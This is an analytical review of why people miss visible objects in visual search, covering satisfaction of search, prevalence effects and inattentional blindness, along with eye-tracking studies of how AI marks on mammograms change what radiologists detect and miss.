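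In the original article, Wolfe and colleagues also proposed a different explanation for the same misses, that the easy targets led people to end the whole search before they had found the harder ones. The second timer, not the first, would then be responsible. The response times in the first experiment are consistent with this, because people who found nothing gave up slightly sooner in the mixed task than when all six targets were categories. The experiments show convincingly that people miss rare, loosely defined targets, but they don't show which timer causes the misses.

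The participants had memorised the categories and knew that detecting them was part of the task, so none of these misses is inattentional blindness. Wolfe and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it an advantage, because radiologists also know that incidental findings are possible.

### Satisfaction of search

A theory of all such errors should also explain why finding one abnormality makes people more likely to miss another. Radiologists who noticed this pattern in the 1960s assumed that searchers were satisfied by the first find and stopped looking. In Wolfe and colleagues' terms, the first find would make the whole search end sooner.

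Kevin Berbaum and colleagues tested the idea about 30 years later by adding an artificial nodule to half a set of chest X-rays that already contained a real abnormality. Radiologists missed more of the real abnormalities when the nodule was there, but they spent as long on the X-ray as they did without it. This result is the main reason many researchers gave up on early stopping as the explanation.

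Total search time can stay about the same even when radiologists change how they spend it. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later CT experiment by Berbaum's group in which radiologists spent nine seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the others, so the total barely changed. Another group found shorter searches on X-rays with two abnormalities when radiologists had at most 30 seconds. This is weak evidence because time ran out on more than 80% of the X-rays, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*.

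Hollingworth and colleagues returned to the question with a task called "Ghosts in the Forest". Sixty people without medical training searched pictures of dense forest for half-transparent faces. Some pictures contained an obvious face, some a faint one, and some both. Participants found 58% of the faint faces when they appeared alone and 48% of the same faces when there was also an obvious one. Eighteen radiologists who did the task found 69% and 50%, respectively.

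The lay participants also stopped sooner after finding a face. They searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up when they missed a lone faint face, but for 12.8 seconds, not counting the time spent reporting the first face, when they found the obvious face and missed the faint one. People who searched longer after finding a face tended to show a smaller satisfaction-of-search effect (r = −0.32). That correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people, so early stopping is probably one cause among several.

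Stopping sooner was also a reasonable strategy. Of the 60 pictures, 48 contained at least one face and 12 contained two. The chance that a picture contained a face was therefore 80%, but after a participant found one, the chance of a second was 25%. Participants did not know these proportions, but they could have learned them during the experiment. In another experiment that the review describes, people who expected a second target searched for longer after finding the first.

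Two other explanations have at least as much support in the review. One is that finding a target makes people look for more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage search, people missed fewer second targets when both targets were identical, though they still missed some. The other is that dealing with the first target uses up attention or memory needed to detect the second. People are especially likely to miss a second target if their eyes reach it about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, the period of the attentional blink. They miss fewer second targets if the first one disappears once found.

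Wolfe and colleagues' account can accommodate all three explanations of satisfaction of search. Early stopping corresponds to the second timer, a preference for similar targets to guidance, and the attentional blink to the limit on how many items can be in progress at once. This makes the account a convenient framework, but satisfaction of search is a poor test of it because the account could have fit any of these results.

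The account is also compatible with no effect, which was the result in the third of the 2017 hybrid search experiments when displays contained one specific and one categorical target. If finding one had no influence on finding the other, people should have found both in about 61% of these displays, and they found both in 62%. When both targets were categorical, people found both 57% of the time, more than the 42% expected by chance. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that finding the first target reminded people to look for others. The account doesn't predict when finding one target will hurt, help or make no difference to finding another.

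Researchers can measure satisfaction of search repeatedly in the same person, which they cannot do with inattentional blindness. They compare how often the person finds targets that appear alone and similar targets that appear alongside another.

### The prevalence effect

The account makes a more definite prediction about rare targets. When a target is rare, people should demand more evidence before reporting it and give up sooner when they find nothing. Both changes increase misses, and the first also reduces false alarms.

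*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared on half the trials, 16% when they appeared on one trial in ten, and 30% when they appeared on one in a hundred. Participants could look for as long as they liked, so a limit on viewing time does not explain why they missed more of the rare targets.

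Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the same thing happens in breast cancer screening. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Because they added them slowly, the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where the share was 50%.

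The first two rows of the table give the published results. The last two convert them into discriminability and criterion, using

d′ = z(share of cancers flagged) − z(share of healthy cases flagged)

c = −½ × [z(share of cancers flagged) + z(share of healthy cases flagged)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

| | Hospital, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
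|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists' miss rate for the same cancers was two and a half times as high in the hospital as in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six, so the missed cancers were visible.

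The criterion shifted towards "no" when cancer was rare, as the account predicts. But this shift doesn't explain the whole difference. If discriminability had stayed at its hospital level, radiologists who caught 88% of the cancers would have flagged about 42% of the healthy cases, but they flagged only 27%. They may have searched more thoroughly in the laboratory, which would fit the idea that people give up sooner when targets are rare. Chance could also explain the apparent gain in discriminability, since the hospital figures come from single readings of 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases.

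The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that flagging a healthy woman would do her no harm. That alone could have made them readier to report cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the hospital, where the patients seemed real, but this does not address the lesser consequences of a false alarm in the laboratory. The researchers could not easily have tested high prevalence in the hospital, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer. Laboratory experiments that varied only how often targets appeared are better evidence that rarity itself causes misses. The mammography results make it likely that the effect also occurs in professional work, but its size there remains uncertain.

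Wolfe and colleagues' account suggests a link between missed cancers in screening and inattentional blindness, although the two are different errors. If the threshold for reporting a target rises as the target becomes rarer, it should be highest for an object that has never appeared in a lung scan.

### Expected objects, unexpected circumstances

If expectations change thresholds, people should sometimes miss an unexpected object even while attending to it. *Expectation-based blindness* (Zivony and Eimer, 2022) reports something close to this in experiments with 613 participants. Participants watched a rapid stream of items in one place and had to identify the item marked by a cue. The target came from the same category for 19 trials. On the 20th it came from a different one, and participants often failed to notice it. Guidance can't easily explain these misses, because the targets were cued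 and appeared where people were already looking. A high threshold or an early discard explains them better, although the items in a rapid stream are visible far more briefly than a tumour on a scan.

A result from visual search is harder to explain with these theories. In *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness*, Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to look for a circle among rings that each had a tiny gap. Over 32 trials, they missed 37% of the circles. On the 33rd trial, the gaps were five times as wide, which should have made the unbroken circle stand out. Yet 36% of the participants missed it. On later trials with the same wide gaps, they missed only 5% of the circles.

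Thirty-six per cent of 25 people is nine people, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 55%. The close match with the earlier 37% is therefore partly luck, but the miss rate on the surprise trial was clearly higher than 5%.

The circle was the same target people had been looking for all along, so it was not an unlikely object with a high threshold, and its features should have attracted attention rather than repelled it. Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness for a salient target in visual search*, also recorded gaze in an earlier version of the experiment. They concluded that the hard searches had taught people to focus on a small area at a time, which kept them from benefiting when the target became easy to see. Wolfe and colleagues' account can explain this as a failure of selection, but only if the functional visual field depends on how hard people expect the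 search to be, as well as on the target and the clutter around it.

Surprise is another possible explanation, since the whole display changed on the 33rd trial and the change itself may have distracted people. Still, *How Does Awareness Impact the Expression of the Expectancy Effect* (Paquette and Schmidt, 2026) describes related findings from a different laboratory, where people who expected a hard search and got an easy one could be slower and less well guided than people who knew what was coming. If the same applies to radiology, a radiologist who has spent an hour looking for faint nodules could be worse at noticing an obvious mass, though these experiments did not involve reading scans.

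Ernst and colleagues call missing the circle a form of inattentional blindness, but it does not meet Hults and colleagues' conditions, because the circle was expected and detecting it was the task. It is better described as a looked-but-failed-to-see error.

### One mechanism or several

Hults and colleagues suggest that the difference may be more than terminology, and that people may miss an unexpected object through a different mechanism from the one that makes them miss an object they know could be there. Their main evidence is the meta-analysis by Simons and colleagues, in which tests that predict performance on other attention tasks, including the attentional blink, did little to predict who notices an unexpected object. Kreitz (2015), in *The influence of attention set working memory capacity and expectations*, also found that working memory capacity largely failed to predict noticing.

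The single yes-or-no result from each person weakens this evidence, and an example shows how much. Suppose that people's chances of noticing an unexpected object average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that these chances correlate at 0.5 with working memory. A single yes-or-no result has a variance of 0.25, of which stable differences between people account for 0.15², or 0.0225. The correlation that researchers would observe is

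0.5 × √(0.0225 / 0.25) = 0.15

If researchers could test each person 100 times, they would observe a correlation of about 0.48. The same underlying relationship can therefore look substantial in an ordinary search task and negligible in an experiment with one critical trial. Pooling many studies, as Simons and colleagues did, makes a correlation of 0.15 easier to distinguish from zero but doesn't make it larger.

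A real difference could also arise without separate mechanisms. Wolfe and colleagues' process has several parts, and people who are good at one needn't be good at another. For example, working memory might help someone keep a list of six targets in mind without affecting how strongly the colour white guides attention. Both sides could then be right, since misses of expected and unexpected objects would arise at different points in the same system. Some misses may even arise after perception, through forgetting or reluctance to answer. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) includes both among its six kinds of failure.

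The account's main weakness is its flexibility, which lets it explain almost any single miss afterwards. One can attribute a miss to selection or guidance if the radiologist never looked at the object, and to the timer or the threshold if she did. Wolfe and colleagues present the account as a diagram and a description, without fitting its thresholds and timers to data.

The account's individual parts make predictions that are easier to prove wrong. If the item timer causes the misses in hybrid search, eye tracking should show that people look at missed categorical targets about as often as they look at specific ones. If people hardly ever looked at the targets they missed, the timer could not be the main cause. Guidance predicts that unexpected objects that resemble the target are easier to notice than others, and Most and colleagues' experiments with grey shapes found this.

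Testing whether one process causes both kinds of miss requires an experiment that includes both. Researchers could ask two groups to search for the same moderately difficult targets, but give one group many easy targets as well. On Wolfe and colleagues' account, the easy targets should shorten the timer, making that group miss more of the difficult ones. That group should also be more likely to miss an unexpected object in the last display, provided that the object takes some time to recognise. If they missed more of the difficult targets but noticed the unexpected object as often as the other group did, that would support Hults and colleagues' suggestion of separate mechanisms. With one critical trial per participant, the experiment would need several hundred people to detect a moderate difference.

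## Whether the missed object was seen but not reported

Theories of missed objects try to explain why people fail to see things, but most of the experiments behind them record only whether people report them. A radiologist who says after reading a scan that he noticed nothing odd may have seen nothing, but he may also have seen a vague dark shape, seen the object and forgotten it, or doubted that it was worth mentioning. Researchers have usually taken "no" to mean that the person saw nothing. Some theories of consciousness rely on that interpretation, because it suggests that people are aware only of what they attend to. The distinction also matters to hospitals, because a radiologist who half-saw a tumour and did not report it needs different help from one who never saw it.

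### Six ways of failing to see

In *Six ways of failing to see*, Nartker and colleagues distinguish perceptual failures, which occur before a person has a conscious image of the object, from post-perceptual failures, which occur afterwards. The table adds an invented radiology example for each.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Early visual processing fails, so the person sees nothing | A nodule is on the screen only while the radiologist's eyes are jumping between two spots, when vision is suppressed |
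| Perceptual | The visual system processes the object, but the person has no conscious experience of it | A mass attracts the radiologist's gaze without her ever being aware of it |
| Perceptual | The person sees the object in a degraded form | The gorilla looks like a dark smudge |
| Post-perceptual | The person sees the object without noticing it | The radiologist sees the whole slice, but the mass never registers as a separate thing |
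| Post-perceptual | The person sees the object but isn't confident enough to say so | The radiologist suspects a faint shadow and decides not to report it |
| Post-perceptual | The person sees the object and forgets it | The radiologist sees a swollen lymph node early on and has forgotten it by the time she dictates her report |

Some of these categories are controversial, because researchers disagree about whether anyone can consciously see a thing without noticing it and whether unconscious perception exists. Nartker and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive. The list has no obvious place, for instance, for a radiologist who clearly sees an extra rib but doesn't report it because it seems harmless. Several failures can also combine. For example, inattention may leave someone with only a weak impression of an object, which makes them reluctant to mention it.

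### Asking people to guess

To test whether people picked up anything about an object they deny noticing, researchers can tell them it was there and make them guess one of its features. With two equally likely options, people who saw nothing should be right about half the time. A few earlier studies tried this, but a 2022 meta-analysis found that their samples were too small and that the effect disappeared after correction for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often.

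Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) used much larger samples in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. More than 25,000 people took part in five online experiments, and the analyses included about 19,000 of them. Each person had a single critical trial.

The first experiment was a version of Mack and Rock's cross task. On the fourth trial, a vertical red line appeared with the cross for 200 milliseconds, near the left or right edge of the display. The researchers asked people whether they had noticed anything unusual that wasn't there on previous trials. They then told everyone about the line and asked which side it had been on.

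Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 (28.6%) said they had noticed nothing unusual. Yet 68 of these 107 (63.6%; 95% interval 54% to 73%) picked the correct side.

The simplest way to interpret this figure is to suppose that some deniers knew the side and the rest guessed. If k is the share who knew, then

k + (1 − k) / 2 = 0.636

k = 2 × 0.636 − 1 ≈ 0.27

On this model, about 27% of the deniers, or 29 people, knew where the line had been. The interval for that share is about 8% to 46%.

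A reviewer did the same calculation in the peer reviews that eLife published with Nartker and colleagues' paper. Moving those 29 people out of the group who missed the line lowers the miss rate from 29% to 21%. The reviewer concluded that a yes-or-no question exaggerates inattentional blindness by up to about eight percentage points, and called this conclusion "modest but important".

Even that estimate may be too high. Eight of the 267 people who said they had noticed something picked the wrong side, so some of the others in that group had probably guessed too. Of all 374 people, 87.4% picked the correct side, which under the same model means that 25% didn't know it. The 28.6% miss rate from the yes-or-no question would then be off by less than four percentage points overall.

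Nartker and colleagues reject the know-or-guess model because it assumes that people either see something or don't. In signal detection theory, which they prefer, everyone has some noisy evidence for a line on the left and some for a line on the right, and picks the side with more. A person can have an impression of the line and still choose wrongly because noise adds evidence for the other side. All 107 deniers could have had a faint impression, just strong enough to make them right 64% of the time.

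Nartker and colleagues pooled the answers and analysed them as if they came from one "super subject". This shows whether the group had information about the line. But because each person answered only once, the experiment can't distinguish 29 people who knew which side the line was on from 107 who had a slight inkling.

### Larger samples and longer views

The other four experiments suggest that the deniers knew less than the first one indicated. The last column of the table applies the know-or-guess model to each experiment, using figures from the peer reviews. This allows a rough comparison even if the model is wrong.

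| Experiment | Unexpected object | Number of deniers | Share of deniers who knew, if the rest guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 107 | Side 27% |
| 2 | Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 234 | Colour 17% |
| 3 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 1,634 | Side 12% |
| 4 | Black or white shape, 5 seconds | 560 | Colour 31%, shape 8%, side 4% |
| 5 | Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 2,339 | Shape 9%, colour 5%, side 1% |

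(For the fourth experiment, the paper's methods section gives 417 deniers, but that is the number of people who noticed the shape.)

The third experiment repeated the first with 15 times as many people who denied noticing the object, and about 56% of them chose the correct side. The larger sample makes this a better estimate than the first experiment's 63.6%, and it is still above chance.

In the last two experiments, people counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges of a box while an extra circle or triangle crossed it. The colour result in the fourth experiment is misleading. People followed either white or black squares and ignored the other colour, and the miss rate was 87% for shapes in the ignored colour and 29% for shapes in the followed colour. Someone who had seen nothing could therefore guess the ignored colour and usually be right. In the fifth experiment, everyone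 followed white squares and the shape was orange or green, which removed the clue. The share who seemed to know the colour fell to 5%.

The third experiment also tested whether people who denied noticing anything unusual knew which side the object was on only if they were unsure of their denial. Among the 204 who said they were highly confident in their denial, discriminability for the side was 0.34, equivalent to about 60% correct if they had no preference for left or right.

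The reviewer suspected that some of the 204 confident deniers had misread the questions, because 18 of them were also highly confident about the side, and 14 of those 18 were right. Mistaken clicks could also explain some denials. Confident noticers outnumbered confident deniers by 13 to one, so if just 1% of the noticers had clicked "no" by accident, they would have made up about an eighth of the confident deniers. But anyone who misclicked would have been sure of the side, so most of them should be among the 18, and Nartker and colleagues report that the rest were still above chance.

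Strangely, the 601 moderately confident deniers did worse than the highly confident ones. They were right only about 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. If confidence reflected how little people had seen, the highly confident deniers should have done worst. Their result needs to be replicated before readers can rely on it much.

### How readily people say yes

In three of the experiments, Nartker and colleagues also showed some people no unexpected object and asked them the same question. This let them measure false alarms, which earlier experiments on inattentional blindness had almost never measured. With the false alarms, they could calculate discriminability (d′) and criterion (c) using the same formulas as for Evans and colleagues' mammograms. A positive c means that people tended to answer "no".

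In the fifth experiment, 71% of the 8,069 people shown a shape said yes, as did 7.2% of the 2,761 people shown none. (A standard correction that prevents rates of zero raises the second figure to 7.3%.) Since z(0.71) ≈ 0.55 and z(0.073) ≈ −1.45,

d′ ≈ 0.55 + 1.45 = 2.00

c ≈ −½ × (0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45

The criterion was also conservative in the second experiment (0.31) and the fourth (0.85). Nartker and colleagues conclude that people underreport what they see. They might be unsure that what they saw counts as unusual, or worry that admitting they saw it would suggest they had neglected the main task.

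If the signal detection model is right, people with the same discriminability and a neutral criterion would have missed the shape 16% of the time instead of 29%, but their false alarms would have risen from 7% to 16%.

But a positive c doesn't prove that anyone held back. Suppose that 69% of the people shown a shape saw it clearly and said so. The other 31% saw nothing and, like the people shown no shape, said yes 7.3% of the time. Then

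share who say yes = 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.073 ≈ 0.71

This gives the same c of 0.45, although every person who saw the shape reported it. The reviewer similarly objected that for c to be zero in this experiment, about 800 of the 2,761 people shown nothing would have had to say they had noticed something, and it is hard to see why honest people would do that.

Nartker and colleagues reply that signal detection theory has worked well in many fields, and that assuming the evidence varies either more or less when an object is present barely changes c. Neither point rules out a mixture of people who saw the shape clearly and people who saw nothing. In the fifth experiment, the deniers' guesses were barely better than chance, which fits such a mixture fairly well. But the guesses don't settle the matter, because people could have sensed that something was there without knowing its shape or colour.

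### Whether a correct guess means conscious seeing

People may be able to guess correctly about things they never consciously saw. The standard example is blindsight, in which people with damage to the brain's visual cortex deny seeing an object but can often say where it is. Michael Cohen, another of the paper's reviewers, compared the participants who denied seeing the object to people in masked priming experiments, who say they did not see a briefly shown target but still guess its features better than chance.

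Nartker and colleagues argue that a deliberate, correct judgement about an object is evidence of conscious seeing unless there is good reason to think otherwise. They call this claim tentative and gave it less emphasis after eLife's editors rated the evidence for it "incomplete" in the first round of review. Their main claim is only that people who deny seeing the object have, as a group, some information about it. The Transmitter's headline, *Attention not necessary for visual awareness, large study suggests*, makes a stronger claim. The article also reports that more than half of the deniers guessed correctly, without mentioning that half would have done so by chance.

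The reviewer suggested a more ordinary explanation for some of the correct guesses. A coloured line is not unusual in a psychology experiment, so people might have seen it, answered "no", and realised only at the next question what the researchers meant. Nartker and colleagues note that they dropped the word "unusual" in the last two experiments and people still guessed colour and shape better than chance. But apart from the inflated colour result, the effect was much smaller in those experiments, so the wording may explain some of the correct guesses.

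Cohen also objected that many researchers, including Simons and Chabris in the original gorilla experiment, already ask several questions. Nartker and colleagues replied that the later questions in that experiment may have led only one more viewer to report the unexpected event because people dislike contradicting an answer they have just given. Asking for a guess avoids this problem because viewers can guess without taking back a "no".

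None of the five experiments included a full-attention trial, in which people look for the object and nothing else. The researchers did not want to use such trials to exclude people, but the reviewer noted that they could have run them without excluding anyone. Without these trials, nobody knows how many of the online participants missed the object because they blinked, looked away or had a poor screen. This does not undermine the correct guesses, but it makes it harder to say how many of the other deniers missed the object through inattention.

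### Seen and then forgotten

Jeremy Wolfe gave the name "inattentional amnesia" to the idea that people see an unattended object but do not store it in memory. A person watching the ball game might see the gorilla but not remember it when the film ends. Forgetting can't be complete in every case, because people who denied seeing an object still guessed about it better than chance.

Asking people to report an odd event the moment they see it rules out forgetting, but it also warns them to expect one. In *Inattentional blindness reflects limitations on perception, not memory*, Ward and Scholl (2014) found a way to produce inattentional blindness repeatedly in the same people. They tested 100 people who had already missed one unexpected object. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Wide awake and seeing nothing*, 13 of them missed another event even though they had been told to report anything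 new immediately.

For those 13 people, forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The results from the other 87 are harder to interpret, because the instruction may have made them more attentive, and any of them could have seen and forgotten the first object. The experiment therefore shows that inattentional blindness can occur without forgetting, but not how often forgetting causes people not to report an object.

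Rensink (2025) describes a different approach in the conference abstract *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*. People tracked moving items, and on half of 300 trials a test item, such as an arrow, appeared briefly among them and served as a cue. If people had seen a cue normally and then forgotten it, it should have affected them in the same way as a cue they reported seeing. The effects differed, and Rensink concluded that the misses were mostly failures of perception.

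This is good evidence against the idea that people see the item clearly and then forget it. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they see it faintly, because a faint impression could also affect people differently from a clear one. Rensink attributes the misses to a lack of attention rather than a lack of expectation, because people knew that test items would appear on half the trials. Because they knew this, the misses are not clear cases of inattentional blindness under Hults and colleagues' conditions.

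The best evidence for forgetting comes from driving. In *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019) had people drive a simulator built around a real car up to a junction with traffic approaching from both sides. In the first of three studies, the screen sometimes went blank when drivers reached the junction, and they had to say what was coming. Together, the 30 drivers failed to report 14 of 90 motorcycles (16%), compared with 4 of 360 cars (1%).

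Across the three studies, drivers failed to report 13 to 18% of motorcycles, often after looking straight at them. How long they had looked made no apparent difference, but they were more likely to leave out a motorcycle if they had made several head movements between looking at it and the memory test. Robbins and colleagues suggest that what drivers saw later displaced the motorcycle from short-term memory, and that some crashes blamed on failing to see are cases of "saw but forgot".

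This explanation fits the results, but cause and effect could be reversed. A driver who hasn't registered a motorcycle may keep looking for traffic and so make more head movements. Researchers could separate the two explanations by controlling what drivers do after looking at the motorcycle, for example by having a randomly chosen half check the other side of the road again before they answer.

Radiologists also look at many other things between seeing an abnormality and reporting it, so they could plausibly forget a slightly enlarged lymph node seen two minutes earlier. Forgetting is a less plausible reason for not reporting the gorilla, because the radiologists scrolled past it more than four times on average and would have had to forget it each time.

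### What the radiologists' answers leave open

The experiments with CT scans can't show whether radiologists saw more than they reported. Drew and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about the gorilla, and Williams and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about the breast mass. Neither team asked its final questions of radiologists whose last scan had contained nothing unexpected, so there is no false alarm rate from which to calculate the radiologists' criterion for saying yes. Williams and colleagues' second study included a normal scan, but those radiologists were working from a checklist.

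Even a false alarm rate might not help much with the gorilla. Hardly any radiologist would report a gorilla that wasn't there, so the criterion c would be strongly conservative whether or not anyone had seen the gorilla and not reported it.

A forced-choice question would be more informative. Cohen imagined asking radiologists who had denied seeing the gorilla whether it was in the left or right lung. If the gorilla's side varied at random, answering correctly more often than chance would show that they had picked up something. But with only 20 deniers, at least 15 would have to answer correctly for the result to be statistically significant. If the true rate of correct answers were 63.6%, as in the first online experiment, the chance of that would be about one in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 105 deniers at that rate, or about 580 at the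 56% found in the larger third experiment. Because 83% of radiologists missed the gorilla, that means recruiting roughly 125 or 700 radiologists.

The online results may not apply to radiologists. The participants had no special training, and in three of the experiments they had a fifth of a second to see a plain coloured line. Radiologists can stop and scroll back, and a strange shape in a lung could have consequences for a patient, so they may be more willing to report it or more wary of raising a false alarm. The experiments that showed objects for five seconds are closer to reading a scan, and in those, participants who said they hadn't noticed the object knew very little about it.

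Most of the radiologists who denied seeing the gorilla probably had no useful impression of it, though a few may have seen a dark smudge. It is less clear whether radiologists who did not report the breast mass failed to see it, because at least one had looked at it for about four seconds, long enough to see something and dismiss it.

These possibilities call for different remedies. Nartker and colleagues note that if people set their criterion too high, instructions or incentives can lower it. A lower criterion would also produce more false alarms. If radiologists who performed like the participants in the fifth online experiment read 1,000 scans, ten of which contained an unexpected tumour, moving to a neutral criterion would lead them to find an average of 1.3 more tumours and raise about 84 more false alarms.

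If radiologists never saw the tumours, encouraging them to report more would add false alarms without finding more tumours. They would need help directing their attention, such as a different way of searching the scan. If they saw the tumours but forgot them, marking each suspicious spot as soon as they see it would make more sense. If they got only a blurred impression because their attention was elsewhere, they might benefit most from looking again, since a clearer view would also give them more confidence to report what they see.

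## Studies of image readers working with AI

An AI system that marks suspicious areas should prevent some misses, whatever their cause, by showing a radiologist where to look. It may also make her look less carefully at the rest of the image. Whether AI reduces or increases looked-but-failed-to-see errors therefore depends largely on how often radiologists miss the abnormalities it doesn't mark correctly.

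This can happen in three ways. The AI may miss a target that the radiologist is also looking for, such as a cancer on a screening mammogram. The abnormality may be outside the AI's scope, such as a breast mass when the system detects only lung nodules. Or the AI may offer a wrong reading, such as "pneumonia" for a tumour, and the radiologist may then see what that reading led her to expect. Most of the experiments concern missed targets or wrong readings. In both, the radiologist knows what she is looking for, so a miss isn't inattentional blindness in Hults and colleagues' strict sense. Abnormalities outside the AI's scope are the most likely to produce inattentional blindness and the least studied.

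### Cancers the AI missed

The most direct test of a missed target is an eye-tracking experiment led by Adnan Taib and Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham, published in *Radiology* in July 2026. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. (Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.) Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI, which marked every region it scored 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

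Taib and colleagues chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 mammograms from healthy women.

| Median or average for the ten readers | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for the 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy cases with false marks that readers correctly passed | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
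| Length of a fixation, healthy cases with false marks | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

(AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* assigns the last row to the missed cancers, but the researchers' own abstract assigns it to the healthy cases.)

The median reader caught ten of the 14 cancers unaided and five or six with the AI. Apparently all ten readers did worse with the AI. AuntMinnie reports p = 0.002, which is the lowest value the paired test can give with ten readers (2 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.002), and the test gives that value only if all ten change in the same direction.

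There were only 14 missed cancers, however, and a different set could have produced a much larger or smaller drop.

The fixed order is a more serious problem. Memory can't easily explain the drop, because remembering the cases should have helped the readers the second time, but a change in their criterion for recall could. With the AI, readers recalled fewer women with cancer and fewer healthy women, including those whose mammograms carried false marks. Perhaps they had become more reluctant to recall anyone, for reasons unrelated to whether the AI had marked a particular spot.

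The table allows a rough estimate of how much this could explain. On the healthy cases, the share that readers wrongly recalled fell from 79% to 61%. On the scale used for discriminability and criterion, that is a shift of

z(0.79) − z(0.61) ≈ 0.52

Applying the same shift to the cancers gives

z(0.71) − 0.52 ≈ 0.05

which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 52%. A general shift of this size would account for roughly 19 of the 32 percentage points and leave 13 that seem specific to the cancers the AI missed. The estimate treats medians as if they described a single reader, and it assumes that false marks had no effect of their own.

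A low AI score may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie describes a healthy case in which the AI displayed three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on it unaided, but only two did so with the AI. If readers treat a low score as a reason to dismiss a spot, they probably treat the absence of a mark the same way, and the general shift would then be part of the AI's effect. Having half the readers use the AI first would have helped to separate the AI's effect from that of a second reading.

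### How little the gaze changed

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area, and that this led them to miss lesions. Radiologist Filippo Pesapane goes further in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism".

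The change in gaze seems much too small to explain why sensitivity fell by almost half. Fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, a drop of about 6%. In a 30-second reading, that is roughly one fewer fixation (13.2 instead of 14.1).

The readers' fixation rate is also oddly low, at about one every two seconds, when people normally make several a second. The researchers presumably counted only longer pauses, or only pauses in selected areas, in which case the readers also looked at many places that were not counted.

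The fixation rate covers the reading of the whole case, and the abstract gives no figure for gaze on the tumour itself, so these misses cannot be sorted into search, recognition and decision errors. A small overall change could still matter if the lost fixation was the one on the tumour. Alternatively, the readers may have looked at the tumours as long as before and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them, which a more thorough search would not prevent.

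### Less searching and better accuracy

In an earlier mammography experiment, gaze changed more and accuracy improved. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had 12 screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without AI. The researchers measured how much of the breast came within 2.5° of a fixation.

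| | Unaided | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast covered by gaze | 11.1% | 9.5% | .004 |
| Time looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | .006 |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | .13 |
| Total reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | .33 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | .06 |
| Healthy cases correctly passed | 89.0% | 91.1% | .46 |
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < .001 |

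The area under the curve is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. It clearly improved, but the changes in sensitivity and in the share of healthy cases correctly passed could be due to chance. The radiologists looked at about 14% less of the breast than before, and they did not reach the lesions any sooner. The AI seems to have changed how long they looked at the lesions once their gaze reached them.

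In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers said that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move quickly through normal cases. The same behaviour could have hurt Taib's readers. The two results are compatible because Gommers and colleagues report averages over all their cases and their AI was very accurate. Jeremy Wolfe points out in an editorial, quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, that the AI alone outperformed the radiologists using it.

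How often the AI misses cancers determines whether it does more good than harm. Suppose that radiologists lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on cancers the AI misses, as Taib's readers did, and gain g points on those it marks. If the AI misses a share m of cancers, radiologists break even when

(1 − m) × g = m × 32

The value of g is only 3.6 points for an AI that misses 10% of cancers, but 17 points for one that misses 35%, as in Taib's set of cases. An accurate AI can thus raise overall sensitivity while making radiologists much worse at detecting the cancers it misses, and a study that reports only the average would not show this loss.

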